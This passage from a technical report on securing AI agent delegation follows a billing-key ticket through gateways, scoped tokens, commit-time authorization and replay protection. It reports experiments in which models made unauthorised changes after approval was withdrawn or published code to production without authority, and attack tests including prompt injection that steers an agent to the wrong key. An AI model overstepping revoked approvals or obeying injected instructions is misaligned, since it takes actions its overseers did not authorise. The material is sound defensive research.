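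The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonating a sender, adding an unauthorised agent to the path and replaying an old request. Five of the 14 each changed one field of the authorization, such as the amount or the beneficiary, and failed because the field no longer matched the protected evidence. When the researchers repeated five attacks 100 times each, the system rejected all 500 attempts. It accepted all 400 legitimate runs.

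The successful attack added permission to approve the reimbursement to the authority that the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The path check compared the order of the agents and the final destination, but it did not compare each agent's scope with the previous one's. A check can therefore verify every name in a chain and still miss an increase in authority. The test covered only this check, so it does not show that an outsider could have got the change past the whole system.

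In a separate experiment, Donno and colleagues gave the hospital agent the shared key as well as its own signing key. The hospital agent raised the maximum amount from EUR 120 to EUR 9000, recomputed the evidence and signed a new request. Every check passed, including the insurance agent's own. The HMAC proved that someone with the shared key had produced the evidence, but not that the amount was the one originally authorised.

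A macaroon would limit the hospital agent more effectively, because an intermediate holder receives only the latest tag, not the key that produced the first one. The hospital agent could add a caveat lowering the maximum to EUR 100, but could not remove the original EUR 120 limit. Donno and colleagues mention macaroons as one remedy, along with preserving the originator's signature throughout the chain.

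The protection was inexpensive in absolute terms, although it made the message about 7.5 times as large:

| Configuration | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| With a signed description of the caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| With authorization evidence added | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| With a signature on each request added | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

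With all the layers in place, 5% of runs took longer than about 13.2 ms, excluding network delays. Donno and colleagues fixed the path in advance and did not test agents that find one another during the work. They also did not test two copies of a request arriving at once, a restart that erases the list of past requests, or several servers checking requests in parallel.

### Computing the limit outside the agents

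In Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, a gateway between the agents and their tools limits the authority each agent passes on, so the design does not rely on the agents to do this. The gateway holds the permissions for each session and computes the next agent's scope as the overlap between the previous agent's scope and the next agent's role. If ticket 17 gives the operations agent permission to read and replace the billing key, and the key agent's role lets it replace or delete any key, the key agent receives permission only to replace the billing key.

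The gateway also keeps a list of prohibited combinations of actions, which can only grow as work moves down the chain. If an agent is allowed both to read confidential documents and to send external email, attenuation alone would not stop it from doing one and then the other. The gateway therefore records what agents have already done in the session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. In 99 test chains of 2 to 8 hops, it permitted or refused every action as Muruaga expected. These tests show that the program follows its specification, but they do not show whether the specification covers real work.

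Attacks from public test collections provide stronger evidence. The gateway blocked all 544 InjecAgent attacks that tried to steal data by combining two actions. Attacks that needed only one permitted action still succeeded in 60.4% of 510 cases. Removing one pair from the list of prohibited combinations let 39.9% of the data-theft attacks through, so that result depends heavily on the list being complete.

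Muruaga also simulated a fully compromised model on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the task area, and in none with it. The gateway also reduced the success rate of attacks that destroyed data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of those that manipulated records from 90.5% to 12.1%.

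Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the gateway reduced the rate at which agents completed the user's task by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated that approval. Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks on the gateway himself, and one of them succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another. The gateway does not check whether the values in a permitted action are harmless, so catching a wrong amount in a permitted payment would require a separate check.

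*Delegation Without Trust* proposes a similar component, called a broker, after comparing nine standards and credential types with eight security requirements. None of the nine meets every requirement. The paper rates only macaroons and Biscuit, a related kind of token, as fully providing attenuation, and it credits neither with key rotation. These ratings involve judgement. Two of its tables rate the same revision of the Model Context Protocol differently on key rotation, revocation and audit.

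The broker issues a new token at each handoff and checks every tool call. Each token covers only the assigned part of the task, is tied to the receiving agent's identity and expires quickly. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions under the broker, compared with all 8,100 if the first agent had forwarded a broad token. The 1.5 figure is the average size of the assigned task, so it confirms that the broker enforced the limit but is little evidence of how narrow real tasks would be. Checking a call took about 2.6 microseconds. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The tests did not include a live model, and the developers have not released the broker's code.

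A broker of this kind still depends on someone defining the task correctly. If a comment on ticket 17 persuades the operations agent to delegate replacing the payroll key, the broker would issue a token for the job because it falls within the operations agent's authority over 40 services. The key agent would then replace the wrong key without exceeding its limits. Preventing this requires a narrower grant at the start of the chain, where the engineer approved replacing one billing key but the operations agent received permission to replace any key.

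## Binding a credential to one exact action

A narrower grant for ticket 17 would describe the change the engineer approved, with enough detail for the key service to allow only that change. The amount of detail needed depends on which misuses the company wants to prevent.

### What to tie a grant to

An issuer can tie a grant to its holder, a service, a resource, an operation with its arguments, and a point in time. Each row in the table includes the ties from the rows above it.

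| Added tie | For ticket 17 | Misuse it stops | Misuse still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The operations agent, which must prove that it holds a cryptographic key | An outsider presents a copy of the token | The agent uses the token at another service that accepts it |
| Service | The key service | Use at any other service | The agent replaces the payroll key |
| Resource | The billing key | Replacement of the payroll key | The agent deletes the billing key |
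| Operation with its arguments | Replace the key and disable the old one at once | Deletion, or a replacement that leaves the leaked key working | The agent replaces the key again at 10:25 for ticket 18 |
| Point in time | Before 10:05 | The replacement at 10:25 | The agent replaces the key twice before 10:05 |

Binding a token to its holder protects against theft, and binding it to a resource and an operation also limits what the rightful holder can do. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested a token with all three bindings in eight prepared cases, including a stolen token presented without its cryptographic key and a request by the rightful holder for an action outside the grant. The service responded correctly in all eight. The researchers wrote the list of permitted actions for each task themselves, so the test doesn't show how a company would produce such a list from a request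 like ticket 17.

### Writing the grant for ticket 17

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label, too crude to express "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines an `authorization_details` field that holds a list of structured objects. Its main example is a payment of €123.50, with the creditor's name and account number. Each object must have a type, which determines what other fields it may contain. The standard supplies a few common fields, such as `actions` and `identifier`, and each service can add its own.

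If the company defined a type for key replacements, the token for ticket 17 might contain the following, with the expiry again written as a clock time:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "duty-engineer",
  "client_id": "operations-agent",
  "aud": "key-service",
  "exp": "10:05",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "key_replacement",
    "actions": ["replace"],
    "identifier": "billing-api-key",
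    "current_version": 7,
    "old_key": "disable_immediately",
    "ticket": "17"
  }]
}
```

The agent includes this object in its authorization request. The authorization server must reject the request if the object's type is unknown or if the object contains a field that doesn't belong to that type. Otherwise, the server shows the details to the engineer. After the engineer consents, the server makes the approved version available to the key service, usually inside the token. The key service then compares each request with the approved version.

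The company would have to invent the last three fields. The `current_version` field makes the key service refuse the request if anyone has replaced the billing key since the engineer approved the change. It also blocks an immediate repeat, because the first replacement creates version 8. Limiting the number of uses in general takes a separate mechanism. The `old_key` field makes sure the leaked key stops working. The `ticket` field is useful to an auditor but doesn't block any requests, because the key service can't see which ticket the agent is working on.

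Separate objects also avoid the unwanted combinations of actions and resources that a broad token exchange can create. The holder may use every action listed in an object on every resource listed in that object, but these permissions don't extend to other objects.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), an IETF working group draft, lets a service that refuses a request return the exact object that the agent should ask for next. The agent passes the object to the authorization server, obtains consent and tries again with the new token. Zehavi, who works for the bank Raiffeisen, wrote that the bank already uses such objects.

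This would spare administrators from granting broad scopes in advance, but it could also help a manipulated agent. If a comment on ticket 17 leads the agent to attempt the payroll change, the key service might reply with a correctly written request for permission to make it. The main protection would then be the engineer reading that request carefully. Zehavi also lets agents reuse tokens obtained this way. A token for recurring debits of up to $100, which can cover an $80 debit, is narrower than a general permission to pay but is not tied to one exact action.

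### A signed grant for one operation

A structured token still passes through the agent, which can use it for as long as the service accepts it. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, in which the agent never receives a usable credential. A separate program, the custodian, holds the company's broad credential for the key service and uses it only for operations that the engineer has signed.

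To set this up, the engineer registers a passkey, a cryptographic credential kept on a device such as a phone. The custodian stores the broad credential encrypted, and only the passkey can produce the key that decrypts it, so someone who copied the custodian's stored data could not read the broad credential.

The protocol describes an operation as three groups of values:

*o* = ((type, target, scope), (redeemer, recipient), (expiry, number of uses)).

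For ticket 17, the type is "use", the target is the stored credential for the key service, and the scope is the exact request to replace the billing key. The redeemer is the custodian. There is no recipient, because nobody will receive the credential. The grant expires at 10:05 and permits one use. The protocol then works as follows:

1. The agent writes its ordinary request to the key service, with a harmless reference in place of the credential.
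2. Software outside the agent converts the request into *o*, and the custodian generates a random value *r* that it will accept only once, within a few minutes.
3. The engineer's device displays *o*. If the engineer approves, the passkey signs β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). The same approval produces the key that unlocks the stored credential.
4. The device sends *o*, *r*, the signature and the unlocking key to the custodian through an encrypted channel.
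5. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks the expiry, recomputes β from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
6. The custodian unlocks the credential, sends the request to the key service and returns only the result to the agent.

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins values. If the agent changed "billing" to "payroll" after step 3, H(*o*) would change, β would no longer match the signature, and the custodian would refuse. Resending captured messages would fail because the custodian has already used up *r*.

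The service that accepts the credential doesn't have to change, because it receives the same one as before. This is useful with services that don't offer narrow tokens. At PocketOS, a custodian could have held the account-wide Railway token and used it only for approved changes to domains. But anyone who found a forgotten copy of the token in a file could still have bypassed the custodian, because Railway would have accepted it from them.

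In tests on one machine, a request through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct one. Yu and colleagues simulated the passkey in software, so these times exclude the time the engineer needs to read the screen and approve, which would be far longer. They have not measured that delay in realistic agent work. For frequent, low-risk operations such as reading an inbox, the protocol allows a standing grant that can be used any number of times until it expires, which saves time but gives up some of the protection.

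### Approvals that go stale before use

A grant can match a request exactly and still be out of date. Suppose the engineer approves the new billing key at 10:01, learns at 10:02 that a payment run is in progress, and withdraws the approval. At 10:03 the agent sends its request with a token that is valid until 10:05. The billing key is still version 7, so every field matches, and the key service makes the change.

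Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization for such cases. At the moment when an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact effect. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | What the service must establish | For ticket 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this effect | The engineer has not withdrawn approval |
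| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The billing key is still version 7 |
| Dependencies | Required earlier steps have finished | A second engineer has completed a review, if the company requires one |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The request is to replace the billing key and disable the old one |
| Eligibility | This part of the workflow may still act | Nobody has cancelled the agent's work on the ticket |

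Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but it can omit the other parts where they don't apply.

The binding matters even if nothing has changed since the approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent has approval to update ticket 42 but sends a request to update ticket 99. The approval is genuine and live, and neither ticket has changed since the approver looked at it. A service that checked only those facts would accept the request, but it should refuse because the approval names ticket 42.

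A subtler error occurs when a service checks the parts separately. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for that version and later revokes it, but approval 3 remains active.

| | Approval is live | Approved version is current | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes | No |
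| Live status from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | No, although each part passes |

The combination in the last row contains only true statements, yet no live approval covers a change to version 8. The person who gave approval 3 had seen a different version of the ticket, and the person who gave approval 4 took it back. If *C* is the set of available justifications, the correct rule is

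∃*J* ∈ *C* such that every required part of *J* is valid.

The faulty check instead accepts the request if each required part is valid in some *J* ∈ *C*, even if the parts come from different justifications. To enforce the correct rule, each issuer signs its statement together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the service refuses to combine statements with different identifiers. The rule also prevents needless refusals. If approval 3 has lapsed but a complete approval 5 covers the same change, the service can accept approval 5.

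Santos-Grueiro used the Lean proof checker to prove that, under this rule, every accepted justification has a live approval for the current version. The proof assumes that issuers are honest, identifiers are unique, and the policy requires a premise. The only examples of mixed approvals are cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, and no one has documented this failure in a product.

### Checking at the moment of the change

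If the key service checked the approval and wrote the new key a moment later, it could write the key after the engineer had withdrawn the approval. The service therefore has to check and write in one indivisible step. In Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, a monitor first looks for a complete justification, and the receiving service then repeats the check as part of the write.

This is harder when one system stores the approvals and another stores the keys, because the key service cannot freeze the approval system's records while it writes. CommitGate has the approval system issue a reservation, a single-use grant that covers the exact effect and expires after a short time τ. The key service consumes the reservation as it makes the change. If each system's clock is within ε of the true time, the change can happen at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. Withdrawing the approval during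 that interval doesn't stop the change, so a reservation limits how stale an approval can be but doesn't eliminate staleness.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) puts the check in an adapter, which is the only component that holds the credential for the external action. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a program's code typically also held the session token used to make it, so the approval was tied to the action. With an agent, the approval may exist only in a chat message or a log, and the service that makes the change never consults it.

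### Evidence from products and experiments

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for flaws, since fixed by the vendors, in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, the approval prompt or stored record left out part of a command, or the product accepted an approval for one folder or machine in another. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script or the applicable policy, and the product went ahead anyway. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection can't show how common such flaws are, but it does show that scope mismatches deserve at least as much attention as stale approvals.

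The largest experiment tested whether models notice that they have lost permission. Five models worked through 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In each run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking. The table shows how many runs the agent completed by making an unauthorised change when the service did not check for one.

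| Model | No signal | Notice | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused the other requests. The first column partly reflects the test design, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent's ordinary tools could not have revealed the change. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made unauthorised changes in eight of them. Notices worked well for the three most capable models. Of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice condition, 12 happened because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. A checking tool helped much less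 because only GPT-5.6 Sol used it consistently.

Ordinary measures of success don't detect these failures. In another test, Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and revoked permission just before the agent's first change. Agents made the unauthorised change in 13 of 15 runs, and the benchmark's scorer counted all 13 as successes.

LangChain, an agent toolkit, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, then run it without rereading the approval or the state of the outside system. When Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during that pause, LangChain carried out all 28 affected writes. The same writes failed when CommitGate checked them. Better models can't solve this problem when approval arrives after the model has finished its turn, because the model can't intervene between the change and the write.

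In the OpenHands tests, coding agents fixed bugs and published the result after someone had silently revoked approval for production. When the release service checked only the state of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published code that passed its tests, but without authority, in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the approval, none of their 12 attempts reached production. In 11 of those runs, the agent instead published to the fallback named in the instructions, a staging environment for which it had separate approval. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their results are weak evidence.

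Compared with a simpler program that makes the same checks, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, and less than one millisecond on average to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures therefore measure the time added by CommitGate's general design and exclude the time needed to check approvals.

### Where exact binding falls short

The receiving service has to enforce every tie. A correct `authorization_details` object doesn't restrict the credential if the key service reads only the scope, or if another route to the keys skips the check. Information can also be lost before it reaches the key service. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a class of failures in which one safeguard passes a security-relevant fact to the next in a weaker or altered form. In ticket 17's chain, the tool server might omit the instruction to disable the old key, and the key service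 would then replace the key while the leaked one continued to work.

Someone must also decide which requests count as the same action. If the key service accepts both "billing" and "billing-prod" as names for one key, comparing the text would wrongly refuse a request that uses the other name. If "billing" means different keys in two regions, the same comparison could permit the wrong change. Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no standard way to compare two authorization objects, because the meaning of their fields depends on the service. For example, permission to write might include permission to read in one service but not in another.

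Yu and colleagues state this difficulty as conditions on their proof, which holds only if *o* contains every field that affects what the request can do, the engineer's device displays those fields faithfully, and the agent can't add anything after approval. The engineer's device and the custodian must also encode *o* identically. These conditions are reasonable, but someone has to meet them separately for each kind of request. The cryptography cannot detect a missing field, and it cannot help if the engineer approves a harmful operation that the device displays correctly.

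Binding an approval to too much can block legitimate actions. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. In another test, 16 workers tried to change one resource at the same time using approvals for the same version. The first succeeded, and the service refused the other 15. Those refusals are correct if all 16 are trying to replace a billing key, but not if they are adding comments to a ticket.

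A policy can also leave out a fact that matters. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested another system that checks authority at the moment of the change, using attacks from *CONTINUITY*. The system accepted all 700 harmless cases and correctly handled every kind of change its policy represented, but it permitted invalid effects in 25% of the attack suite because those attacks depended on facts outside the policy. Ticket 17's grant would have the same weakness if it left out the payment run.

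*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable alone and still complete a sequence the user has forbidden, and that a reviewer who approves each action separately cannot detect this. Muruaga's gateway blocks such sequences with its list of prohibited combinations, whereas this paper proposes showing the reviewer what the pending action would complete, along with the evidence from earlier steps.

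Exact grants are also inconvenient for an agent that changes its plan, because each new action needs a new grant. In 42 of the runs in which Santos-Grueiro's protected service faced a change, there was still an authorised way to finish, such as completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 of the 42 and Sonnet in 16. Exact grants inconvenience users too. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that structured requests lead to a confirmation for every call, and that users respond by turning on automatic approval. This is somewhat overstated, since a service can define a type that covers a range of values. But a type that allows payments up to $500 would permit a payment of $499 when the user had asked for $100.

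One proposal derives permission from the task itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance to Citi from a Chase account. Chase uses a language model to translate the task into the call it should expect, and Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to any other recipient. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

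The method assumes that the task is unambiguous, that each service translates it correctly, and that the user reviews it before submitting. A request for a new billing key could meet these conditions, but Ticket 18, the complaint about late invoices, could not, because it does not establish which call to make. The agent would have to investigate before proposing a change, and the engineer would still have to approve each change.

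## Why a server can mistake a retry for a replay

An exact grant limits what the operations agent can change, but the key service may still receive two requests for the one change the engineer approved. The second could be a retry the agent sent because it got no reply, or a replay by someone who copied the first. The retry and the replay may be identical byte for byte.

### The unknown outcome

Birrell and Nelson, in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984), describe a system at Xerox that let a program on one computer run a procedure on another. If a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the call failed with an error, the procedure had run once or not at all, and the caller had no way to learn which. In step 4 of ticket 17, three different events leave the agent in the same position:

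| Event | Billing key | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The network loses the request | Still version 7 | Nothing |
| The key service replaces the key, and the network loses the reply | Now version 8 | Nothing |
| The network delays the request | Version 7, later version 8 | Nothing yet |

If the agent never retries, the leaked key may stay in use. But retrying can also do harm if the key service doesn't check which version it is replacing. Suppose the network has only delayed the first request. The agent sends a second one, receives version 8 and loads it into billing. When the first request then arrives, the key service creates version 9 and disables version 8, so billing stops. An attacker who resends a copy of the request causes the same failure.

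The Xerox system removed some duplicates automatically. Each call carried the identity of the calling machine and process and a sequence number that only went up. The receiving machine kept a table of the last number from each caller and discarded any packet whose number was not higher. It could delete an idle caller's entry after about five minutes, because by then duplicates were unlikely to arrive.

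This worked for packets that the communication software resent by itself. But if the call failed and the program called again, the second call got a new number, so the receiving machine ran the procedure again. Likewise, an agent's network software can mark two packets as copies of one message, but it can't determine whether a second tool call from the model retries the first action or requests a new one.

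### How a server detects a repeated message

An attacker can benefit from replaying a message without being able to read it. The *replay cache* documentation for krb5, MIT's implementation of the Kerberos authentication system, gives an example. A user sends an encrypted command to delete the first message in a mailbox. An attacker records the command and sends it again, and the server deletes a different message, which is now first.

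To detect such copies, a server needs a nonce, a time window and a memory of the nonces it has received:

1. The client adds a random nonce and the current time to its request and signs them.
2. The server verifies the signature, so an attacker can't change either value.
3. The server refuses the request if its time falls outside the window, for example because it is more than five minutes old.
4. The server looks for the nonce in its memory. If the nonce is there, the server refuses the request. If not, the server records it in the same indivisible step, so that two copies arriving together can't both pass.
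5. The server deletes the nonce once the window has passed, because step 3 would now stop any copy.

The number of nonces to remember is *N* = λ*w*, where λ is the number of requests per second and *w* is the window in seconds. At 200 requests per second, with a 32-byte fingerprint of each nonce, the server needs the following:

| Window | Nonces to remember | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12,000 | 0.4 MB |
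| 5 minutes | 60,000 | 1.9 MB |
| 24 hours | 17,280,000 | 553 MB |

Without a window, the server would have to store every nonce forever, adding about 6.3 billion a year at this rate. A window that also allows for fast clocks needs somewhat more memory. If the server accepts timestamps up to five minutes ahead, a request from a client whose clock is five minutes fast stays valid for ten minutes after it arrives.

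Storing a few megabytes is easy, but keeping the list complete is harder. If the server restarts and loses the list, an attacker can resend any request from the last five minutes. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) requires a server in this position to reject all requests until the window has passed, which locks out honest clients too. Servers that share an identity must also share the list or protect against replay in another way.

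### Key-bound tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, usually called DPoP, applies this method to access tokens. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, tie each token to a cryptographic key that the client holds. With every request, the client sends the token and a newly signed proof, which contains:

- a unique identifier with at least 96 random bits, or an equivalent standard identifier;
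- the HTTP method, such as POST;
- the address of the request, without any query;
- the time at which the client created the proof;
- a fingerprint of the access token.

Someone who steals only the token can't produce a proof, and someone who copies both can use them only at the same address, with the same method, and while the proof is recent. If the server also remembers the identifiers it has received, it rejects the copy even under those conditions. Fett and colleagues permit this check but don't require it, because several servers behind one address may not share memory.

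Fett and colleagues recommend that a client sign a new proof for every retry. For ticket 17, assuming that the key service remembers identifiers and makes no other check for duplicates, this has the following results:

| Request | Proof identifier | DPoP check | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first request, whose reply the network loses | A | Passes | Creates version 8 |
| The agent's retry with a new proof | B | Passes | Creates version 9 |
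| An attacker's copy of the first request | A | Fails | None |
| The agent's retry with the old proof | A | Fails | None, but the agent still has no result |

The check stops the attacker and lets the honest agent through, but it also lets the agent replace the key twice, because DPoP detects repeated proofs, not repeated actions. To limit the number of replacements, the key service has to check the authorization separately from the request.

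The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. If the key service uses the same address for all key replacements and doesn't store proof identifiers, an attacker with a recent token and proof could attach them to a request for a new payroll key. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to keep attackers from obtaining or altering a request in transit.

A server can also supply a value for the client to include in its proofs. Fett and colleagues call this value a nonce, although clients may use it many times. It limits how long a proof remains valid. Without it, a bank employee could sign proofs with future times on a bank computer and use them later on another machine. If a proof lacks the current value, the server refuses the request and sends the value, and the client tries again. This retry is safe because the client knows from the refusal that the server did not act on the request.

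### How Kerberos came to refuse honest requests

A check for replays can also mistake an honest request for an attack. In Kerberos, a client obtains a ticket from a key distribution centre (KDC) and presents it to a service with an authenticator, a short encrypted message containing the client's name and the time. The original design called for services to remember recent authenticators.

Bellovin and Merritt (1990) warned in *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System* that a service might mistake a retry for a replay on networks that don't guarantee delivery. If the network lost the service's answer, the client would resend its request, and the service might refuse it and raise a false alarm. They suggested that the client create a new authenticator each time it resends a request, as DPoP clients now do with proofs.

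Neuman's specification allows two solutions. The client can create a new authenticator for every retry, or the service can recognise the duplicate and send its first reply again. The second method gives an honest client the result it missed without repeating the work.

The rule is stricter for the KDC, which must send a proper reply instead of a replay error if it receives a request identical to one it has recently processed successfully. This is safe because only the named client can use the reply, so an attacker gains nothing by resending the request. If a request for a further ticket reuses an old authenticator but has different content, the KDC should return a replay error, so it compares the whole request and not just the authenticator.

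MIT's *kdc/replay.c* (1991) lets a KDC store each request with its reply and return the stored reply when an identical request arrives. It also records requests that are still in progress. Each entry lasts two minutes, and the store is limited to 10 MB. If a request and its reply together take up 2 KB, the store can hold about 5,000 entries, or 43 requests per second over two minutes. Storing replies takes far more memory than storing nonces. When the store is full, the program discards the oldest entries early.

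Administrators could still find the log confusing, because the KDC recorded the request as a replay even though it had answered it as a retry. Kovara (1996), answering a mailing-list question headed *Replay Found and Retransmitted????*, explained that such a message should follow an earlier log entry for the original response.

Services other than the KDC had a different problem. According to K5Wiki's *replay cache collision avoidance*, MIT's software identified an authenticator by the client's name, the service's name and the time in microseconds. As computers became faster, two different requests more often had the same time, and the service refused the second. If a client sends *n* requests to one service in a second, at random microseconds, the chance that at least two match is about

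1 − e^(−*n*(*n* − 1) / 2,000,000).

This chance is 0.5% for 100 requests and 39% for 1,000. For 60,000 random 96-bit identifiers, the chance of any match is about 2 in 10²⁰.

Tom Yu (2008), who managed Kerberos development at MIT, asked users in *non-KDC replay cache problems?* whether they had received the error "Request is a replay" when there was apparently no replay. Williams (2008) confirmed in a reply with the same title that this happened with Windows clients, which could reuse a timestamp if they started several requests in one second. MIT fixed the problem in release 1.7 by also storing a fingerprint of the encrypted authenticator, which differs even when the names and timestamps match.

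### Refresh tokens that work only once

A client can lose its access altogether if a server treats every repeated credential as stolen. Some authorization servers replace an agent's refresh token each time the agent exchanges it for a new access token, a practice called rotation. If anyone presents an old refresh token again, the server assumes that a thief has a copy and cancels every token descended from it. A lost reply then has the following result:

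1. The agent sends refresh token R1.
2. The server cancels R1 and sends back a new access token and refresh token R2.
3. The network loses the reply, so the agent still has only R1.
4. The agent sends R1 again.
5. The server finds that someone has already used R1 and cancels R2 as well.

The agent can no longer get access tokens, and a person has to authorize it again. The same thing can happen without a network fault if two processes of one agent share a stored refresh token and both send it at nearly the same time.

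Short-lived access tokens increase this risk because they require more renewals. A three-hour job with five-minute access tokens needs 35 renewals after the first token. If the network loses one reply in 1,000, the chance of at least one lockout is 1 − 0.999³⁵, or about 3.4%.

A server can reduce lockouts by accepting the old refresh token for a short grace period, say 30 seconds after its first use, so that the agent's retry succeeds. However, a thief who sends the old token within that period also receives new tokens, and the server raises no alarm. A longer grace period prevents more lockouts but gives a thief more time to use the token.

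DPoP makes this compromise safer. Fett and colleagues require the server to tie a refresh token to the client's cryptographic key if the client uses DPoP and has no other credentials to identify itself. A thief who has copied only R1 then can't use it during the grace period, but a thief who can run code inside the agent's program still can, because that code can make the program sign a proof.

### Idempotency keys

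An idempotency key identifies the intended action, whereas replay detection and rotation track messages and credentials. The client generates a random key for each action and sends it with every attempt, so the server can match a retry to the original request even if the retry has a new DPoP proof or access token.

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same intended effect as performing it once. Disabling version 7 of the billing key is idempotent, but creating a new version is not. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common way to make such operations safe to retry. The service stores the key, a fingerprint of the request's content and the result. It should then respond as follows:

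| Key | Content | First request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Any | None | Process the request and store the result |
| Already used | Same | Finished | Return the stored result, whether success or error |
| Already used | Same | In progress | Return a conflict error (status code 409) |
| Already used | Different | Finished or in progress | Refuse (status code 422) |
| Missing, but required | Any | Not applicable | Refuse (status code 400) |

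The server treats every request with a new key as a new action, even if the content is the same. This lets a customer deliberately make two identical payments, but the protection fails if an agent changes the key when it retries.

The fingerprint is optional in the draft, but leaving it out is risky. If the agent mistakenly sent a request for a new payroll key with the idempotency key from the billing request, a service without fingerprints could return the stored success for billing, and the agent would conclude that it had replaced the payroll key. The fingerprint also has to cover the right fields. If it covered the whole request, the service would reject a genuine retry in which the agent had only reworded a comment. If it left out the instruction to disable the old key, the service would treat two requests as the same even when only one of them included that instruction.

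The service also has to store the idempotency key and make the change in one indivisible step. If it replaced the billing key and then crashed before recording the idempotency key, a retry would replace the billing key again. If it recorded the idempotency key first and then crashed, it would have no record after restarting of whether it had made the change. If one database holds both records, it can usually combine the two steps. If the service has to call another company to make the change, it needs to pass on an idempotency key that the other company will honour.

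Jena and Dalal warn that an attacker who guesses another client's idempotency key may be able to retrieve the result stored under it. For ticket 17, that result could contain the new billing key. They recommend random idempotency keys and a lookup that combines the idempotency key with client information that only the service knows.

The service can't keep every result forever, so under the draft it should publish an expiry policy if it deletes old keys. It treats a retry that arrives after the deletion as a new action. For ticket 17, the service should keep the record at least until the grant expires at 10:05, because it refuses any replacement after that.

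The draft is not a standard, and its October 2025 version expired on 18 April 2026. Jena and Dalal credit the documentation of the payment companies PayPal and Stripe as an influence, and list Stripe among the companies that already use an `Idempotency-Key` header. PayPal uses a header with another name, while Square puts the key in the body of the request. Jena and Dalal caution that a client can't assume a service will respect the key unless it knows the service's rules. The 2023 version of the draft required a conflict error when a retry arrived before the first attempt had finished, but the 2025 version only recommends one.

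*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools, in which the tools that change data require an idempotency key from the caller. Each tool's description includes a list of fields for the key. If a program computed the key from such fields instead of generating it at random, an agent that lost the key could compute it again. The fields would have to distinguish actions that the user intends to be separate. For example, a key computed from "billing" alone would block next month's replacement of the billing credential if the service still had the old record, but a key computed from "billing, version 7" would not.

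### Deciding what to do with a request for ticket 17

Suppose the key service combines these methods. The engineer's grant permits one replacement of the billing key. The agent signs a new DPoP proof for each attempt but reuses the same idempotency key. The service records how many uses of the grant remain and reserves one when it starts a change. "Uses left" means the number remaining when the request arrives.

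| Sender | Idempotency key | Content | Uses left | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a new, valid proof | New | Replace the billing key | 1 | Make the change, store the result and leave no uses |
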